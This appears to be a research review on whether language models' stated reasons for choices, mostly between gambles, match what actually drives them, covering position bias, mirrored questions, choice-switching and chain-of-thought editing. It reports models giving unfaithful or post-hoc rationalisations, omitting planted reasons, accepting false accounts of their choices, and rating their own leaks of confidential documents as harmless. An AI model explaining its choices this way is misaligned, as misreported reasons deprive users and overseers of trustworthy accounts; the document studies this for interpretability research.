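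Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios. Their symmetry score is 1 when a model splits its choices evenly between the two labels and 0 when it always picks the same one. These are the results for seven of the twelve:

| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Symmetry between identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.000 |
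| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.088 |

Most of these models almost always picked the same label. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and all twelve models favoured the better portfolio when one had both a higher return and a lower risk. But when two portfolios are nearly tied, position can determine the choice. A model that chose a portfolio because of its position and then praised its steady returns would be making the same mistake as the shoppers in the stockings experiment, at least as Nisbett and Wilson interpreted it.

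These models therefore lean towards caution, and often towards one position, before they write any reasoning, so written reasons aren't needed to produce those leanings. When a model does reason first, the reasoning may overturn its single-token answer, so that answer isn't necessarily a choice the model had committed to beforehand. For Buchanan and Foster, the natural next question is whether these defaults survive longer deliberation.

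### Comparing a reason with the rule behind the choices

To check a stated reason against behaviour, a researcher needs a separate estimate of what drives the choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made such estimates for decisions about drugs, public policies and software. In the drugs version, each option had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither option was better on all four. The model picked an option and named one attribute as the most important, in a reply such as "A. Safety."

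From the choices on 400 problems for each topic, they fitted a formula for the probability *p* that a model picks Option A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

Here d_f is A's lead over B on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2 steps, and β_f is the attribute's weight. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and A is high on safety while B is low, safety contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 towards A. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice.

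Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each with more and with less reasoning. On new problems, the formula matched 80.4% of their choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave all four attributes equal weight. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policy.

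In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice, so either would be a fair answer. In the quarter of cases with the narrowest gap between the top two attributes, the named attribute was not the top one 42.0% of the time. In the quarter with the widest gap, this happened 11.0% of the time, and those mismatches are much better evidence of misreporting.

Some evidence also suggests that the driver inferred by the formula influenced choices more than the attribute the model named. In 314 cases where the two differed, the researchers deleted each in turn from the descriptions. Deleting the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the models often named an attribute that mattered, though usually not the one that mattered most.

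In a further test, the same models rated how decisive each difference between the options was, this time in a fresh conversation and without making a choice. Their top-rated attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time. Overall, models explaining their own choices did no better than the same models rating the options without choosing. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people's explanations are ones an onlooker could supply. The reply format also put the choice before the attribute, so the word "Safety" cannot have produced the choice, although in the conditions with more reasoning the models did some thinking before giving either.

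### Why the rule is harder to find for gambles

Freedman and Toni could vary safety without changing efficacy, but a single change to a gamble's payoffs or probabilities can alter several of its features. Raising the chance of winning $92 in the lottery raises its average payoff and also makes it less likely to pay under $27. To find out which of these affects a model's choice, a researcher has to change payoffs and probabilities together so that one feature changes while the other stays the same.

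Whether a self-description matches the pattern of choices can also depend on the formula fitted to those choices. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to their human participants' choices. In the version with a loss-aversion parameter, the risk preference σ was 0.04, which indicates extreme caution. In the version with separate reliability parameters for gains and losses, it was 0.87, which is close to risk-neutral. Both versions fitted the data about equally well. If these participants had called themselves very cautious, their description would have matched the first estimate but not the second.

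No single formula suits all models, either. When the prompt stated the odds, the preferred version predicted the choices of the three frontier reasoning models almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.96 to 1.00. For the four frontier conversational models, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.87. If a conversational model's stated reason conflicts with the fitted rule, the rule may be wrong.

A rule can also fit one gamble but fail on a similar one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss *n*. Each possible toss adds (1/2)ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. People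 nevertheless offer only small sums to play, and so did most of the models. With a moderate amount of randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 made finite bids, and the median was $10.

The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, paying $2²⁰ if none had landed heads, which reduces the expected value to $21. This time, 26 models fell into the category that Huang and colleagues call computationally rational, which for this game normally means a bid of exactly $21. The figures for the two games imply that at least 11 models bid more for the shortened game than for the original, even though the original always pays at least as much. Neither caution, which could explain the $10 bids, nor expected value, which could explain the $21 bids, accounts for both.

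Huang and colleagues collected only numbers in their main experiment, so it contains no stated reasons to check. In one variation, however, the models had to write down the expected value before bidding, and 23 of the 28 still made a finite bid for the original game. The researchers had excluded models that could not do the calculation, so most of these models presumably wrote that the expected value was infinite and then offered a few dollars. That isn't necessarily irrational, as people do the same, but it means that a model can calculate the expected value correctly and then make a choice that doesn't follow from it. In the shortened game, 25 models given the same instruction still made bids that tracked the mathematical limit, so the calculation would have looked like the obvious reason for those bids.

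### Mirrored questions

A mirrored question reverses only the wording, unlike a shortened game, which changes the facts that a model can cite. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) used 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction.

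One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example they print, it dropped the hemisphere comparison and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

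A single contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The two versions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to that whole family of questions, such as those comparing the lengths of books, leaned at least 5 percentage points towards yes or towards no.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

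| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The rates also cover only one detectable kind of failure, and leave out cases where a model settled on the correct answer first and then wrote a justification.

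Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation, but say that they have not established the direction of causation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and wrong facts might then lead it to the wrong answer without any rationalisation. In about half of the flagged pairs, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. In a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model cited the same facts for both questions but argued from them differently, which faulty recall can't explain.

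For the $27 gamble, a mirrored pair could be "Would you take the lottery over the $27?" and "Would you take the $27 over the lottery?" Three hypothetical models, each answering both questions 100 times, might produce these results:

| Hypothetical model | Yes to the lottery over the $27 | Yes to the $27 over the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the lottery | 90 | 10 |
| Is close to indifferent | 50 | 50 |
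| Tends to say yes | 90 | 90 |

The two numbers should add up to about 100. In the last row they add up to 180, so much of that model's choice depends on the wording. The model might justify accepting the lottery by writing that it averages $31.70, and justify accepting the $27 by writing that the lottery pays less nine times out of ten. Both statements are true under either wording, so they can't by themselves explain why the answer changed. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their test is harder to apply to matters of judgement, where several valid arguments may exist, so with gambles the evidence has to come from the totals.

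Researchers can also reverse the order of the options to estimate how much position affects the choice. Suppose a model takes the sure money 88% of the time when it is listed first and 27% of the time when it is listed second. In log-odds, the first option leads by 2 when it is the sure money and by 1 when it is the gamble. Half the difference, 0.5, is the model's preference for the sure money once position cancels out. Half the sum, 1.5, is the advantage of being listed first. Without that advantage, the model would take the sure money about 62% of the time, so it has a mild preference for safety and a much stronger one for whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster apply the same correction for position to their portfolios.

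If the same model always explained its choices by citing safety or averages, it would omit the largest influence on them, which is the position of the options. Its reasons might still have played a part if position determined which option's merits it considered first, as Newell and Shanks argued about the stocking experiment.

### Predicting choices from explanations

The mirrored test detects only errors, so it finds less as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of tests that rely on mistakes, and propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

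In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer, along with another real profile that differs in at most two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

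gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%.

Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model. The gain was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the model's chain of thought instead of its explanation to the user. This is strong evidence against the view that models' stated reasons are uninformative about their choices.

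To test how much of this comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. A model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from having any competent explanation of the answer.

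Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when every predictor that reads it gets the next case wrong. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models in their breakdown and 15.1% for the smallest. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

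None of these tasks was a gamble, and the gain ranged from 42.8% for diabetes cases to 6.0% for moral dilemmas like the one above. Gambles, like the dilemmas, have no agreed right answer, which is some reason to expect a smaller gain. Randomness in the model's answers would also limit the gain. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, because the model sometimes answers the same question differently. Choices between closely matched gambles may be even less stable.

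The test is easy to adapt. Suppose a model chooses the original lottery over the $27, and its stated reason is that the lottery's worst outcome is only $2 less. The experimenter then offers a lottery that pays $10 with 90% probability and $227 with 10% probability. The average is still $31.70, but the worst outcome is now $17 less than the $27. An observer who believes the stated reason should predict that the model will switch to the $27. If the stated reason had been the lottery's higher average, the observer should predict that the model will stay with the lottery.

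A correct prediction would support the explanation without showing that the written reason caused the choice. The model might have chosen the lottery for that reason before writing anything, or an unstated preference might have produced both the choice and the written reason. A wrong prediction is also ambiguous, since the model may have chosen partly at random or relied on different considerations in the two choices. Fitted rules and mirrored questions can't show causation either. They show which reasons and choices occur together, whereas experiments with edited or swapped reasoning change the reasoning while keeping the gamble the same.

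### Questionnaires, lotteries and advice

A self-report about risk in general is a broader claim than a reason for one choice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether such self-reports predict anything. They gave 54 models two sets of lottery choices and two risk questionnaires designed for people, with questions about activities such as skydiving. The models also advised people who had written in about real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model compared the replies and judged which advice was riskier.

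Models' questionnaire answers predicted how risky their advice was, but their lottery choices did not. In one analysis of about 44,000 replies, each extra point on a seven-point questionnaire was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in how often a model recommended the riskier option. The risk attitude of the person asking had no detectable effect on the advice, so the models were probably not just telling people what they wanted to hear. Five newer models tested later showed roughly the same relationship between questionnaire answers and advice.

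The evidence is thinner than one might expect from 54 models. Twenty-five of them failed lenient checks of competence or consistency, which left 29 for the main analysis. Models from the same developer tended to score alike, so these 29 are not independent cases. The link between the questionnaire and written advice grew stronger when the models reasoned more, and at the lowest reasoning setting Fish and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

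The 547 human participants showed a partly similar pattern. Their questionnaire answers predicted whether they preferred riskier advice, but their lottery choices did not. Neither predicted how risky their own written advice was.

Training may have made a model bold or cautious in both its questionnaire answers and its advice, so the answers need not cause the advice. Finding out whether they do requires interventions that change one and measure the other.

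The lotteries may have failed as predictors partly because many models treated the question as a maths problem when the top prize was $10, and recommended whichever option had the higher expected value. Fish and colleagues had to raise the stakes to $1,000 or more before the models' answers differed much, and even these larger lotteries did not predict advice. Most of Anthropic's models were relatively bold on the questionnaire but relatively cautious on the large lotteries. A model that calls itself cautious may therefore describe its career advice fairly and still choose the lottery over the $27 because it has calculated that the lottery has the higher expected value.

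## Explanations models give after a choice has been made

Users often ask a model for its reasons after it has answered. Such an explanation comes too late to affect the choice. It may give the real cause, or it may only be a plausible story fitted to the visible answer, which any reader of the conversation could produce. None of the relevant experiments used gambles. One came fairly close by having models rate how dangerous an action was. The others used a guessing game, quiz questions, lists and judgements about pieces of text, and involved no risk.

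### Reasons for a choice that never happened

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a test in which models had no earlier choice to recover. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program wrote the "DONE", so the text up to that point was the same in every run. Since a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the models had chosen, their answers ranged across all ten.

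Once the conversation included a model's answer naming an option, its later answers agreed with that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations matched whichever option it had named. In a control condition, the prompt gave the model a secret choice of option 8 and the reason that it was even-numbered. The model's explanations then gave that reason.

The control rules out an uninteresting explanation of the results, that asking a model "why did you choose that?" always produces an invention. The same question retrieved a reason when the prompt contained one. But the model only had to read that reason, and it never chose option 8 because of it, since the experimenter supplied both the choice and the reason. The control therefore can't show whether a model could report a reason that existed only in its activations.

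The same argument applies to a gamble when the model answers with a single letter. Suppose it takes the lottery over the $27 in six runs out of ten. Its internal state is identical in all ten runs until the software draws a letter at random from the model's probabilities. "I took the lottery because it averages $4.70 more" may correctly explain why the lottery has a 60% chance, but no reason can explain why the runs ended differently. If the model reasons in writing first, the runs diverge before the final answer, and each contains its own reasoning that a later explanation could describe.

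### Causes that explanations leave out

The prompt in Shkolnikov's control labelled the reason as a reason. Models' explanations are much less likely to identify a cause that has no such label. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert less than 2% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time.

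These models may have built their explanations from the answer alone, or the expert's opinion may have shaped the explanations without appearing in them. To find out, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This shifted the model's predictions for the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting outside activations, regardless of what they represented. Other tests of the models' internals did not settle the question either.

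A model may also leave out a reason it could report. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted an instruction into the reasoning of three models to omit an obvious item from a list, such as Einstein from the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then asked the models why the item was missing.

| Model | Gave the planted reason when it was hatred of humans | Gave it when it was milder |
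|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

One of the milder reasons was that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the follow-up questions seem to include lists that still contained the item. But both kinds of reason were planted in the same place, so access alone doesn't explain the gap. How acceptable a reason sounds seems to affect whether a model repeats it. This matters for gambles because "I prefer certainty" sounds like a more acceptable reason for taking the $27 than "it came first on the page".

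### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Researchers can also test an explanation by switching the choice, as in the experiments with faces and pension funds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with people who compare AI answers, a task that provides training data for many chatbots. Fifty online workers each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. After four of the pairs, Wu immediately presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 switches (9%).

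Of the 182 justifications that raised no objection, 69 described the answer the person had chosen, 42 (23%) described the substitute and 71 were too vague to classify. That 23% is close to the 20% in the pension experiment, so a missed switch again led to a clearly invented reason in only a minority of cases. Nine people who never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire, so the 9% understates how many noticed something.

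Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to each of 15 models from eight providers. After a model picked one answer, the user calmly said it had preferred the other ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger. Wu varied how much the model had written before the user's false claim. In a separate condition, the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it.

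| What the model had written | What the user said next | How often the model went along |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice and its reasons | It had preferred the other answer | 1.5% or less in nine models; 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| Only the letter of its choice | It had preferred the other answer | Significantly more often in four of the 15 models |
| Its choice and its reasons | The other answer was much better and it should reconsider | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

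The last row leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, because a coding error had mixed the false statement with the pressure.

The nine models that almost always corrected the user did not need self-knowledge to do so, because their choice and reasons were a few lines further up. The condition with only a letter is more informative. There, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false statements, up from 1.5%, which is the result that Wu's abstract emphasises. This change was not typical, as six models stayed close to zero in both conditions and one changed in the opposite direction.

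When Wu asked for only a letter, most of the models wrote no reasons, so they had less text to consult and may also have chosen differently. The letter stayed in the conversation, where it contradicted the user's false statement. When DeepSeek-R1 accepted that statement, it did so despite having a record of its real choice.

In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3, a user made false statements about which response the model had chosen. The model corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases and accepted the false statement in one. In that case, it had picked Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but then wrote that its choice was A and praised A as clear and relevant. The new reasons can't explain the original choice, but the model may have changed its preference instead of misreporting it.

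Wu also found that models were more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak. However, Wu classed a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human raters' choice, which is not the same as the model being close to indifferent. Offering the model the same gamble repeatedly would measure indifference directly, by showing how often it takes each option.

### Answers shown as the model's own

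A visible choice can affect a model's confidence as well as what it writes. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

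When asked which of two numbers was even, the model abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it 74.5% of the time, but abandoned its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the earlier answer. Its preference for the earlier answer also depended on whose answer it was. When the researchers said that the first answer to a latitude question came from another model, showing that answer made almost no difference: the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

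An explanation written after a choice may therefore express more confidence than the model had when it chose. The latitude questions had right answers and no payoffs, so it is unclear whether a model would stick to its choice of lottery in the same way.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with risk. Models rated the danger of actions such as forwarding confidential documents, and often gave lower ratings when an action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the bias depended mostly on where the action appeared. Danger meant harm from an action, with no stated probabilities or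 payoffs, but the result suggests comparing how risky a model rates a lottery it has just chosen with how it rates the same lottery in a new conversation.

### Self-criticism and accuracy

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) shows why an explanation that admits a mistake is not necessarily more trustworthy than one that defends it, even though it can seem so. Six models read three short exam answers and tried to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their guesses.

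DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. It was also the least accurate model. With no information about where the texts came from, it matched 23% of them correctly, while guessing would give 33%. Its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%.

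Having more mistakes to admit can't fully explain a model's self-criticism, because GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate, at 25%, and used self-critical words in only 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may be right, because the model usually attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult. Lee's study is evidence that frank self-criticism does not indicate good judgement, but it used only three texts and counted words without checking whether the explanations were true.

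### Deferring to the user or trusting the transcript

The main objection to choice switching in models is that accepting a false account of a choice may have little to do with self-knowledge. The model may be deferring to the user or treating the conversation as an accurate record.

In Wu's pressure condition, most models gave up their choice once the user had expressed a different opinion, which shows how strong deference can be. But most of them also corrected the user about what they had chosen, so models that defer on a judgement don't automatically defer on a fact. Deference is still the simplest explanation for the six models that accepted more of the false statements, especially as the user's "Great" made disagreement slightly awkward.

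Models usually have good reason to trust the transcript. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced the word "the" with unrelated words while 19 open models were writing. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that addressed the odd word typically gave an innocent cause, such as a typo or a joke. One model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!" These explanations were false, but for a model that has only the text to go on, a typo is a far more likely cause than tampering.

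Models sometimes have more than the text to go on, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an unlikely word in a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it said that the word was intentional and made up a reason for using it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state. The model could apparently check whether the word fitted that state, even though the reason it gave was false.

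Information about the original choice may also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its explanation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models false earlier answers about minor preferences, and the models often returned to their usual choice without mentioning that the text was not theirs. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models predict the next word more confidently after their own text than after another model's, and that this implicit recognition uses a different mechanism from explicit reports of inserted text. A model's failure to mention a switch is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the original choice.

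### Running the switch on a gamble

Nobody appears to have published a version of this experiment with gambles, but it would be easy to run. The experimenter would first offer the $27 and the lottery many times, in both orders, and have the model reply with only a letter. Suppose it takes the lottery in 95% of runs. In a run where it took the lottery, the experimenter then writes, "So you took the sure $27. What made that the better option?" After the model answers, the experimenter offers the same gamble again in different words.

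| What the model says | What it chooses next | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| It took the lottery | Lottery | It read the transcript correctly, which doesn't show how it chose |
| It took the $27 because it prefers certainty | Lottery | It went along with a false account, but its choice did not change |
| It took the $27 because it prefers certainty | $27 | Its preference has changed, or it is staying consistent with the account |
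| It took the $27 because of the higher average or the $92 prize | Either | Its reason fits the lottery, so its original leaning may have shaped the explanation |

The last result would resemble the 69 justifications in which Wu's raters described the answer they had actually chosen. It would be weaker evidence, though, because the gamble is still in the conversation and the model could work out the lottery's merits again.

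A test for deference could have the user make a different mistake in some conversations, such as saying the top prize was $95 instead of $92. A model that accepts the wrong prize as readily as the wrong choice is probably deferring to the user in general. If it corrects the prize but accepts the wrong choice, its difficulty is more specific to its own choices.

Changing the letter in the transcript would remove the contradiction between the user and the record, but the model couldn't then tell a planted choice from its own. It takes the $27 unprompted in 5% of runs, and those transcripts are identical to the altered ones, so it will explain a planted $27 in the same way as one it picked itself. If it denies making the planted choice, it would also deny its own rare choices of the $27, so the denial shows only that the choice is unusual for the model. A model that picks each option equally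 often doesn't have even that clue.

An experimenter could test whether a model's preference has really changed by offering it a new gamble in the same conversation. A model that has become more cautious should favour the safe option again, while one that was only staying consistent with its recorded answer should choose as it normally would. But a model might also choose the safe option because it is playing the cautious character the conversation has assigned to it.

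## Editing or swapping the written reasoning

An experimenter can test whether the reasons a model wrote before choosing influenced its choice by changing the written reasoning, keeping the question the same and letting the model answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced most tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using school science, algebra and general knowledge questions. Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on a model's own risky choices.

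### What each edit isolates

| Edit | In the $27 gamble | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The model answers as soon as it has read the gamble | Whether it needs written reasoning to reach its usual choice |
| Cut it short | The reasoning stops after the first or second sentence | The point after which more reasoning makes no difference |
| Replace it with filler | The model reads a row of dots of the same length | Whether extra computation matters, as opposed to the words |
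| Insert a mistake | The text puts the lottery's average at $21.70 and the model continues from there | Whether the content of the text affects the choice |
| Paraphrase it | A second model rewrites the argument in other words | Whether the choice depends on wording as well as meaning |
| Swap it | The model answers after reading another model's reasoning | How much of the difference between two models' answers moves with the text |

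Filler is a useful control because a model performs some computation for every token it reads, so even meaningless text gives it additional computation to use on a problem. Paraphrasing tests whether word choice or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss.

### What Lanham and colleagues found

The main experiments tested a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as an assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 passages of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. Lanham and colleagues cut each passage short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time.

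The results varied widely by subject. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. In one of those problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

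They also gave each set of questions a score, which is 0 if no edit changes the answer and rises as more edits change it. Cutting the text short scored 0.44 for algebra and 0.02 for the easiest science questions. Inserting mistakes scored higher than cutting in all eight sets, including algebra (0.52) and the easiest science questions (0.07). Cox and colleagues later found a similar pattern in smaller models. Part of the difference between the two kinds of edit in the 2023 study may be noise. After inserting a mistake, the researchers had the model write the rest of the passage afresh, and fresh reasoning can reach a different answer even without a mistake in it. This would be especially likely for a gamble where the model is almost equally likely to choose either option.

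Filler text did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone did not help the model solve problems. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning of each passage and let the model write the rest, because the final steps almost always state the answer and a full paraphrase would have given it to the model.

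How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning helped. Logic questions had the second-highest score for reliance, but reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point. Reliance depended more on model size. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight question sets, and on addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and sums got easier. Calculating the lottery's average takes two multiplications and an addition, which today's leading models hardly need to write down. The addition results provide little evidence about how models judge whether an extra $4.70 is worth the risk, which is a different kind of question.

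Later researchers adapted the tests. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a companion study, found that mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed answers most often when the model had split a question into parts and answered each part separately. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used the tests to score individual answers. It classes the reasoning after a step as unfaithful if replacing all of it with filler leaves the answer unchanged.

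That rule would not suit gambles well, because a single changed answer may be chance, and reasoning that comes too late to affect the choice may still describe it correctly. Lanham and colleagues also make the second point, and add that without an independent record of how the model reached its answer, it is unclear how much weight each test deserves.

### Swapping reasoning about gambles

The closest test in risky choice uses the Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to predict people's choices between gambles. The model wrote 12 attempts at each of 13,102 problems, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt scored 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing Option B, plus a small bonus if the prediction came after the reasoning.

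The researchers then gave 1,462 new problems to the trained model and the original, untrained one. They removed the formatted prediction from the end of each answer, gave each model the other's reasoning, and asked it to finish the answer. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares.

| Reasoning the model used | Untrained model's error | Trained model's error |
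|---|---|---|
| Its own | .0694 | .0148 |
| The other model's | .0212 | .0695 |

An error of .0694 corresponds to a typical miss of about 26 percentage points, and .0148 to about 12. The gap between the two models was .0694 − .0148 = .0546. With the trained model's reasoning, the untrained model closed most of it:

(.0694 − .0212) / .0546 = .0482 / .0546 ≈ 88%.

With the untrained model's reasoning, the trained model lost its whole advantage:

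(.0695 − .0148) / .0546 = .0547 / .0546 ≈ 100%.

Almost all of the difference in accuracy therefore moved with the text. The percentages are less exact than they look. The statistical tests imply about 2,600 predictions per comparison, but 1,462 problems answered under two conditions would give 2,924, so some runs presumably produced no usable prediction. The missing predictions are unlikely to account for an effect this large.

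Zhu and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen to predict the shares directly, without reasoning. They trained one with ordinary fine-tuning on the human data and the other with the method behind Centaur, an earlier model of human behaviour. Both were about as accurate as the model that reasoned, with errors of .0144 and .0155. The researchers then prompted these two versions to reason before predicting, removed the predictions, and gave the remaining text to the untrained model. Its error was .0785 with the first version's reasoning and .0728 with the second's, slightly higher than the .0694 with its own.

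So text from an accurate predictor does not necessarily help another model. The result also suggests that these two versions had learnt something about human choices that they couldn't put into words. But their low errors were measured when they answered immediately, without reasoning first. If reasoning first made their predictions worse, the unhelpful text may have accurately recorded a worse process.

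### An argument or an answer?

The main problem with the swap is that the researchers removed only the formatted prediction. They list producing a final prediction as one kind of thought in the trained model's reasoning, so the remaining text may still have included a remark that about 70% of people would take Option B. The other model would then only have had to copy that number.

The errors fit this explanation well. If both models had copied a number every time, the swapped errors would have been .0148 and .0694, and the actual errors were .0212 and .0695. The second error is more revealing because it comes from the model that training had taught a good deal about how people choose. If that model had weighed the poor argument against what it knew, it should have predicted better than the untrained model did from the same argument, but it did no better.

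Another possible explanation, besides copying, is that training taught the model to put everything it knew into the reasoning and then base its prediction on what that text implied, whether or not it stated a number. Results from a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, are consistent with this. After the same reinforcement learning, its error was .0526, compared with about .016 for versions that predicted without reasoning, and it rarely calculated expected values in its reasoning. Having to reason first seems to have made the smaller model's predictions less accurate.

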